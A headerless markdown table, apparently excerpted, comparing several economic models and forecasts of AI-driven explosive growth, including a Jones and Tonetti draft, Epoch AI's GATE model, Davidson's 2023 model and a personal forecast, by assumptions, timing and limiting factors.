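| Jones and Tonetti, January draft, as Coey reads it | Simulation begins in 2020 | Growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100 | Complementary tasks, elasticity 0.5 | Conditional, and replaced by the March draft |
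| *GATE*, default run | A planner starts investing in 2025 | Growth of 23% in 2027 | Complementary tasks, costs of fast expansion, ceilings on chip and software efficiency | Conditional; Epoch AI does not present it as a forecast |
| Davidson's 2023 model, with every task open to AI | Past trends in computing power continue | World growth of at least 10% a year from 2037 | Complementary tasks and the computing that AI needs to do them | Conditional |
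| Bayesian Investor | Nothing; the date is a calendar year | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 | Limits such as energy after 2030, but little limit from human labour | Personal forecast |
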